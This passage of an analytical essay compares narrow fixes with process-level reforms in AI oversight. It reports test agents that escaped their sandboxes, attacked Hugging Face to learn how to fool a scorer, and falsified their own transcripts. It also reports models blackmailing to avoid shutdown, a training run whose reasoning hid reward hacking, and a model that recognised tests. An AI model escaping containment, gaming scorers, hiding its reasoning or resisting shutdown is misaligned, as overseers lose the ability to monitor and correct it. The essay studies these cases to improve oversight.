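# Process-level and mechanism-level reforms for AI oversight

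## Fixing the failure or fixing how failures are handled

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems do and correcting what goes wrong. Much of it falls to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the rest to governments, courts and outside evaluators. After a failure, they all face the same choice. They can change the thing that failed, by training the model to refuse a kind of request, adding a filter or closing a hole in a test environment. Or they can change how people handle failures in general, including who looks for them, who must be told, who investigates and who has the power to stop the system.

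A mechanism-level fix targets the particular failure that somebody observed, whereas a process-level reform changes how people find, report, investigate, judge or act on failures of any kind. Other industries have long used process-level reforms. Pilots file confidential reports of their own mistakes, independent boards investigate air crashes, operators of North Sea oil platforms must argue in writing that a platform is safe, drug companies must show that a drug works before selling it, and US law protects employees who report corporate fraud. People who want similar arrangements for AI tend to assume that such reforms generalise, meaning that they help against failures of a different kind from the one that prompted them. That assumption matters because the next AI failure may look nothing like the last.

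A response to an incident can be classified by whether it changes the system that failed or the way failures are handled. Two further questions test whether that label is meaningful: whether the response would still be worth having if the incident had been different, and whether it yields information about failures nobody has seen yet. Suppose a company answers a data leak with a new incident form on which every box concerns data leaks. The form is nominally a process-level reform, but it would be useless after any other incident. By contrast, a very broad filter is a mechanism-level reform that may be useful after a dozen different incidents, yet it reveals nothing about failures still to come.

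### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its newest models could hack. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a short piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

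The isolation failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

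Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had the answers to the test, because within hours of the board's appearance they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by the wrong route. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) the whole effort did nothing for the agents' scores. Many of the tasks that prompted the attack may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

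According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the first warnings came around 26 May, when an internal team saw internet access that broke the rules and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and, on 7 July, let the tests resume. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again by a different route and built a new message board. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know that the earlier board existed or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in use nearly six weeks before.

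OpenAI also did not notice the attack while it was going on. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned only a week after the event that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. It linked the attack to its agents on 20 July.

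In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) treat this history as a failure of management rather than of the models. They count 64 days between the first sighting and the discovery of the last copy of the model still running, and describe the period as a series of operational failures in which people saw alerts and chose to carry on. They argue that starting an inquiry with why the agents misbehaved risks building the company's defence for it. This is a good point about the decisions made in June and July. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the models, because a company that stops every run promptly still has to know what its agents are inclined to do.

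### Sorting the responses

OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July was almost purely a mechanism-level fix. Responders identified a route, closed it and let the tests restart. The plan OpenAI published in August was much broader, covering security, monitoring, alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends) and incident response. The company added further measures in November. The table sorts the main measures.

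| Response | What it changes | Worth having after a different incident? | Reveals failures not yet seen? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the route that agents used before 5 July | One internal service | Hardly | No | Mechanism-level |
| Locking away the model behind most of the attack | One model | No | No | Mechanism-level |
| Redesigning the isolation of research systems | The test environment | Yes, if the incident is an escape | Only through its alarms | Mechanism-level, broad |
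| Training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions | The models' behaviour | In part | No | Mechanism-level |
| Monitoring the models' written reasoning | What staff can see | Yes | Yes, if the monitor recognises them | Mixed |
| Using OpenAI's own models to attack its sandboxes | How staff find holes | Yes, if the incident is an escape | Yes, new holes | Process-level, narrow |
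| Pausing a run unless staff can show that a severe alert is false | Who decides, and the default | Yes | No | Process-level |
| Letting employees flag incidents for public disclosure | Who hears of failures | Yes | Yes, for outsiders | Process-level |

OpenAI's new isolation scheme does more than its label suggests. OpenAI assumed that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised through an unknown flaw, and put independent layers of control around each. That should help against escapes by routes that no engineer has thought of. It does much less to control an agent whose task already requires access to outside systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions.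 A stronger sandbox would not address one of these cases, in which agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

Cotra has a different objection to relying on isolation. She told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that concentrating on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be far more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if their motivations stay the same. She proposes developing the science and minimum standards that would leave models without the motivation to cheat, along with rules enforced uniformly on every company. Only the rules are a process-level reform. Changing models' motivations goes much deeper than patching a sandbox, perhaps as deep as the root cause (the underlying condition that made the failure possible, rather than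 the event that triggered it), but it is still a change to the thing that failed. It is easy to confuse how deep a reform goes with how general it is. Mowshowitz's (2026) complaint in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI treated its problem as mostly prosaic was largely about depth.

OpenAI's training plans illustrate the difficulty. Each new exercise targets something the agents did in July: they kept at impossible tasks, took orders from other agents, and strayed from their permissions over long runs. OpenAI warned that future incidents may not resemble this one and said its priority was general techniques. Whether training against July's behaviour also reduces other kinds of unwanted behaviour is an empirical question that can't be answered from the incident alone.

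Monitoring is the hardest item to classify. Before July, OpenAI had automatic monitors reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the breach. It now requires them for all reinforcement training (rewarding a model for success at tasks) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, use tools. Extending the coverage is a process-level reform, but the monitor itself is a detector that responds to what it was built to recognise. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Its estimate that the present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach therefore deserves some discount, because OpenAI made those improvements knowing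 what had happened. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the computing load added by monitoring at 20% during development.

The rule about pausing is the clearest process-level reform. In June, the on-call staff reviewed an alert and judged that the run could continue. Under the new rule, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule doesn't mention message boards or hacking, so it also covers severe alerts about other kinds of failure. It sets a small burden of proof, under which missing or inconclusive evidence on safety leads staff to interrupt the experiment instead of leaving the public exposed to the risk.

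The whole package had an early test on 20 September, when a configuration error gave an internal research model limited access to the internet through a different gap from July's. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), whereas in July the agents had been back online for eleven days before the alert that exposed them. The automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

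The sandbox failed a second time. Detection was orders of magnitude faster, but the step from detection to action broke down. This is some evidence for the value of process-level reform, but it comes from a single incident of the same broad kind as July's. The monitors detected an escape by a new route, which is much easier than detecting a new kind of failure.

OpenAI responded partly by fixing how it handles failures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) described Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The most capable research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable. Although Control Room is a piece of engineering, it is a process-level reform because it is used to act on any failure that staff or monitors report. The company had also halted training and evaluation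 of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A pause like this fits neither category. It ends the exposure temporarily without changing the system or how failures are handled, so its value depends on what the company does in the meantime.

People outside OpenAI mostly asked for process-level changes. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. California sued OpenAI in November over what it said were at least 80 escapes from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. Such an order could be a mechanism-level reform if it specifies sandboxes, or a process-level one if it specifies who must investigate the next escape.

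OpenAI's own proposals have moved in the same direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to adopt common transparency rules and support independent assessments. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was also a process-level response, but OpenAI set its scope and arranged it as a one-off, which does not commit the company to inviting outsiders again.

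### Why the difference might matter

The classic argument for why the distinction matters comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), holds that a regulator needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. For example, a heating system with no means of cooling cannot keep a house comfortable in hot weather, however well it is programmed.

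The law follows from counting. Suppose a regulator has *R* responses to *D* possible disturbances, and no single response leads two different disturbances to the same result. Then at least one response has to deal with *D*/*R* or more disturbances, each with a different result, so the regulator cannot hold the number of different results below *D*/*R*. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 100 results are possible, when the regulator wanted one. The regulator can lower that minimum only by having more responses.

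A narrow mechanism-level fix adds one response to a developer's stock. If there are many kinds of failure and each needs its own response, a developer that relies on such fixes falls behind for as long as the kinds of failure outnumber the incidents it has had. That condition doesn't always hold, because some responses deal with many kinds of failure at once. Cutting a test environment off from every network, for example, would defeat many escape routes, including unknown ones. Where such a measure is practical, the law gives no reason to prefer a process-level reform.

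Ashby's other idea bears more directly on process. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he described systems with two feedback loops. The first corrects disturbances with the responses the system already has. The second acts only when a vital quantity leaves its safe range, and it changes the regulator itself. Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show the principle. It had four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its scale. When a needle swung too far, a switch moved that unit to a new setting, chosen without any plan, and the switching went on until all four units settled down. The homeostat could recover from disturbances that Ashby had made no provision for. It could safely fail many times before it settled, because a needle at the end of its scale does no harm.

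Process-level reform is an attempt to give AI oversight a second loop of this kind. Other fields have similar ideas. *Organizational Learning* (Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, 1978) distinguishes single-loop learning, in which people correct an error but leave the underlying rules and goals alone, from double-loop learning, in which they revise the rules and goals that produced it. The response of OpenAI's staff on 5 July was single-loop learning. In law, *Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) examines rules that let a firm choose its safety measures but require it to analyse its own hazards, plan for them and keep records of how the plan works, as food-safety rules do for food processors. The paper argues that this approach is most useful where firms differ widely and a regulator has trouble measuring the results it cares about. Frontier AI fits that description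 fairly well, but the approach leaves a lot to the firm, which may let the cost of remedies influence its analysis of hazards.

### A toy example

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. In it, an AI system can fail in 1,000 equally likely ways and suffers 100 incidents, each drawn at random from the 1,000.

A developer that patches only the kind of failure it has just seen will cover very little. If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of failure, the chance that any given kind turns up in none of 100 incidents is 0.999^100, or about 0.90. After patching the failure seen in each incident, the developer would still have about 90% of the kinds left to fix.

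Now let the 1,000 kinds fall into 50 classes of 20 related kinds, and let the developer investigate each incident well enough to find and fix the whole class. A given class escapes any one incident with probability 0.98, and it escapes all 100 with probability 0.98^100, about 0.13. Only 13% of the kinds remain. The patching developer would need roughly 2,000 incidents to get that far. (The investigating developer still has to make mechanism-level fixes, of course. What the investigation supplies is the knowledge of where the class begins and ends.)

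The result depends on generous assumptions. One is that the failures are survivable. If each incident had a 1% chance of being a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 100 without one would be about 37%. Another is that failures really do fall into classes and that investigators find them. If only half the investigations succeed and the rest end in an ordinary patch, about 35% of the kinds of failure stay open instead of 13%. The example also assumes that new models bring no new kinds of failure. If a new model replaces half of the 1,000 kinds with new ones that none of the old fixes cover, the uncovered share rises to 57% for the developer that investigates and 95% for the one that patches, so investigation is still ahead but by a much smaller margin.

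Assuming that all kinds of failure are equally likely also overstates the advantage of process-level reform. In practice, a few kinds probably cause most of the trouble. Patching failures as they turn up would then remove the common kinds early, and a developer could cut its incidents sharply while leaving most of the rare kinds unfixed. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the worst failures are among the rare ones.

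### Five conditions for borrowing a reform

Reforms that worked in aviation or medicine did so under particular circumstances. The toy example and the Hugging Face breach suggest five conditions that a historical reform should meet in both its own industry and AI before anyone relies on the comparison.

1. *Failures are frequent and survivable.* People learn from failures only if there are enough of them to learn from and somebody is left to do the learning. AI seems to supply the numbers. California counts at least 80 escapes at one company, eWeek noted that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases of their own in which models reached real organisations during tests, and the day before OpenAI owned up to the Hugging Face breach it had described a separate escape, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. All of these were survivable. Many of the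 people most worried about AI fear a failure that would not be.

2. *The record of failures can be trusted.* An air-crash investigator can assume that the aircraft did not edit its flight recorder. In July agents worked hard at altering the transcripts of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. What they saw was small in scale, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, with no sign of a plan to deceive people. It is still an unusual problem for an investigator to have.

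3. *Lessons carry over to the next system.* An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a flaw that investigators find in one aircraft is worth fixing in hundreds. Frontier developers replace their models within months. Bad habits can certainly persist through a model's development: OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for improvising channels to one another, well before the July tests. It is less clear that a remedy worked out on one model will hold for its successor.

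4. *Those who report or investigate are independent and protected.* A person who may lose a job over a report, or an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to get through the door, has reasons to see less. The company usually holds the evidence as well, and in AI it holds nearly all of it.

5. *Someone must act on the findings.* This is the condition that OpenAI's own record puts in doubt most plainly. A team saw the message board in May and the tests continued. An alert in June reached people who had the chance to stop the run and advised against it. In September the warning took 15 minutes to arrive, and the switch did not work.

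## Refusal patches and filters

When a model misbehaves, its developer usually has two quick remedies: train the model to act differently in that situation, or leave it unchanged and put a filter around it. Both are mechanism-level fixes, and researchers have measured them closely enough to give a fair idea of their scope.

### Making a refusal patch

To build a refusal patch, staff first collect requests that the model answered but should have declined, from user reports or their own testing. They usually have a language model write many more requests like these. To get a good answer to each request, they can write the answers themselves, or sample many from a model and keep those that a second model rates as acceptable.

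The developer then fine-tunes the model. This short round of extra training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the good answers more probable. In the simplest version, the training minimises the sum of −log *p*(answer | request) over the whole collection, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the good answer. Finally, the developer tests the model again on bad requests that were not used in the training. The developer also tests it on harmless requests, because a model trained to refuse may start refusing too much.

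This procedure doesn't specify why the model should refuse. The examples fit many possible rules, some broad and some absurdly narrow, and the model learns one of them during fine-tuning without anyone choosing it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem after publishing tests in 2025. In the tests, models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away. Anthropic measured it with three honeypots, which are test scenarios that offer the model a tempting wrong option, in this case blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong option 22% of the time.

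The researchers first tried an ordinary patch. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios closely resembling the honeypots used in the test, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted, totalling about 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then changed the answers by giving the model an extra instruction, while it generated them, to think about ethics, openness and human authority. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the bait, but now tended to explain why. The best version of this data cut the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each data set and got similar results, so the quantity of data doesn't explain the difference. A larger set of 85 million tokens lowered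 the rate to about 1%.

### How far the training carries

Training on honeypot-like cases did not improve Anthropic's results on an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. If the honeypots had been its only measure, Anthropic could have declared the problem solved.

In a quite different data set, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the effect of 85 million tokens of honeypots on the original tests, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without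 that step, the model misbehaved in the honeypot tests 19% of the time.

Anthropic's released models give some support to the same conclusion. Anthropic trained only two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on honeypot-like cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

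Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the root cause and concluded that it was mainly a gap in coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without software tools, whereas the honeypots put the model to work as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the old training conversations produced a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were of no use there. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

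This is good evidence that a change to the model can help with failures that the designers of the change had not seen. The evidence comes from one company and mostly from mid-sized and small models. The failures are also similar in that each involves a model doing something wrong that it could have declined to do. The researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

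A more recent assessment from the same company is gloomier. Lindsey (2026) writes for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. *Interpretability team priorities update* argues that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, since some training data carries over well but most of what developers try may not.

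It's also hard to predict which training data will generalize. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents discussing a different specification of how it should behave, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. How far a patch generalizes therefore depends partly on what the model learned before, so a developer can't assume that last year's patch will have the same effect on this year's model.

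### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that scores text and blocks anything that scores too high, without changing the main model. An input filter scores the user's request before the main model answers. An output filter scores the answer as the main model writes it, and can cut it off partway.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method for training filters. Staff list the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. (They call this list a constitution too, but it has nothing to do with Claude's character.) A language model then generates many examples of each kind. Engineers vary the examples, add ordinary harmless text, and train the filters on the result. If a new danger emerges, they can amend the list and generate new examples.

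Sharma and colleagues tested the first version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they also raised the share of real traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 23%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper successor. It scores the request and the answer together, because an answer can look innocent on its own. It also works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which reuses the activations, the numbers that the main model computes anyway as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

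*p*(harm) = σ(*W*·*ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are the learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

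When the probe's score is high, the system sends the exchange to a second filter, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small Haiku model, and combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month of real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second filter. The engineers could make the probe quite sensitive because a false alarm only leads to a check by the second filter.

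Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four versions of the system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
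|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One filter scoring request and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The most solid result is that the newest design adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, down from about 23% for the older design. A developer therefore has little reason to switch the newest design off.

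The gain in protection is less certain than it looks, because at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. But the attackers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on the newest version, and none found a single method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such a method against the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

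Refusals are now rare, at one request in 2,000, including correct refusals. Most of the drop from the original 0.38% came before the new design, since the older one refused only 0.073% of requests in this comparison. An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, so chemists and biologists probably get more than their share of false refusals.

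A filter like this covers only the topics on its list. It can catch a weapons question in new wording, so it is much broader than a patch for one prompt. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because what they were doing had nothing to do with nerve gas.

### When a fix hides the failure

A narrow fix can also do harm by removing the sign of a problem while leaving its cause in place. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky for this reason. The model's score on the test improves but the rest of its behaviour hardly changes, so the developer can no longer rely on the test to detect the problem.

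Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the model scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour because it had become very good at recognising tests. Anthropic had trained it on thousands of artificial dilemmas, which could plausibly have taught it what a test looks like, though a more capable model might have worked that out anyway.

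Google has published a more direct measurement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage highlighted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

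Over training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the vocabulary of the reasoning would have thought the model had improved a lot, even though it was getting worse.

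Google had a similar run for comparison, in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Because there were only two small runs, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The accident matters because developers increasingly rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, as OpenAI has since the Hugging Face breach. Even without accidents, that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

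AI developers have sensible precautions against both kinds of damage. Anthropic now looks for fixes that also improve the score on a test kept out of training, and Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Both precautions are process-level reforms because they govern how staff make and judge a fix, whatever the fix is for.

### The cockpit door

Narrow fixes have had much worse consequences in aviation. On 11 September 2001, hijackers got into the cockpits of four American airliners. The United States gave airlines until April 2003 to install reinforced cockpit doors, and other countries followed. The doors are designed to stop a threat from the cabin. On a typical door, crew members in the cabin can enter an emergency code if the pilots don't respond, but a pilot inside can override it, because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code.

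On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain knocked, called out and tried to break the door down. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

It was the third such case in sixteen months. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out the co-pilot and flew the plane into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot locked out the captain and diverted to Geneva, where everyone got off unharmed.

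The doors were still a good idea. Nobody has repeated the attacks of 2001, though this is partly because passengers are now much readier to fight back. Mark Stewart and John Mueller (2008) estimated in *A risk and cost-benefit assessment of United States aviation security measures* that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals. But the doors did not generalise to other threats, and they made a different failure easier. After Germanwings, European regulators kept the doors and recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already required.

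A filter against weapons questions rests on a similar assumption, that the danger comes from the user. The assumption is reasonable for those questions, and the filter doesn't make it easier for the model itself to misbehave. Google's penalty is closer to the Germanwings case because it prevented the people responsible for correcting the misbehaviour from doing so.

### What patches do well

When someone asks a model how to make a nerve agent, a filter can block the answer immediately, while an inquiry would come too late. Kutasov and colleagues have doubts about training on the test, but they think it is sensible for narrow problems such as a particular jailbreak.

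Patches are also getting easier to produce. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked without supervision on 10 categories of failure, including privacy violations. Taking one category at a time, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models with them. For all 10, it found fixes that improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable.

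This weakens the argument against patching from Ashby's law, which is less discouraging when a developer can produce responses overnight instead of adding them slowly, one incident at a time. Somebody still has to notice and measure a failure before Claude can work on it. The honeypot experiments also show that a fix may improve only the score on the target benchmark. Anthropic partly guarded against this by using several benchmarks for each category.

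A filter's effect is easy to measure, which is an advantage. An engineer can run the same attacks before and after installing the filter and compare how many succeed. It is much harder to tell how many failures a new reporting scheme has prevented, and people who want to cut the scheme's funding can use that as an argument.

### Two borderline cases

Some fixes start from one observed failure and try to cover its whole class. In *Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples*, Alwin Peng and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers focus on repairing defences quickly instead of trying to make them perfect. When a new jailbreak appears, a language model writes many variations on it, and engineers retrain the filter on them. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar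 attacks by a factor of more than 15.

Later work extended the idea in two ways. Peng worked on the 2026 filters, whose training examples come from a written list, so the engineers can prepare for an attack before it happens. Anthropic's automated researchers apply a similar loop to the model's own training.

Rapid response automates part of an investigator's work of determining where a class of failures begins and ends. But the language model groups attacks by how they look, whereas a good investigator groups failures by cause. Two jailbreaks that look nothing alike may exploit the same gap in training, and generating variations on one may never produce the other. The retrained filter is therefore a mechanism-level fix, though a broad one. The standing practice of watching for new attacks and responding within hours is a process-level reform, limited to one kind of failure.

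OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 combined the two kinds of response more evenly. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback was a blunt mechanism-level fix, but it had a major advantage because OpenAI could do it without first understanding the problem.

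A few days later, OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

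OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy, and it also changed how it decides whether to launch a model. Behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, could now block a release even when the measurements looked good, and testers' impressions would carry more weight. These changes would have been worth making after a different failure too, and a tester's unease can point to a problem for which no test exists. But they apply only when the company is about to release a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during internal testing.

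## Incident reporting and the aviation model

Incident reporting lets people who saw a failure warn others who could suffer the same one. Without it, a tester's unease may change one company's launch decision but won't help its competitors. Advocates of AI reporting laws usually point to civil aviation, which built its reporting system after a crash that pilots at another airline could have predicted.

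### Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when the aircraft was more than 40 miles out. The pilots thought this meant they could immediately descend to 1,800 feet, a minimum altitude that applied only nearer the airport. The controller assumed the pilots would stay clear of the ground. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

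Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same clearance at night and narrowly missed the same ridge. The crew reported the incident through United's internal scheme, and United warned its own pilots. The warning didn't reach TWA's pilots because the airlines had no channel for sharing such warnings.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addressed the particular failure by changing the rules on approach clearances and requiring airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. It also tried to create the missing reporting channel. Its first attempt, in 1975, ran into difficulty because pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened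 in April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes an incident on a form that has a detachable strip for a name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and remove anything else that could identify the reporter. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can correct it. Many reports also go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter retells some of them for pilots.

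In return, the FAA gives limited immunity. If a person who broke a rule files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

### What the reports achieved

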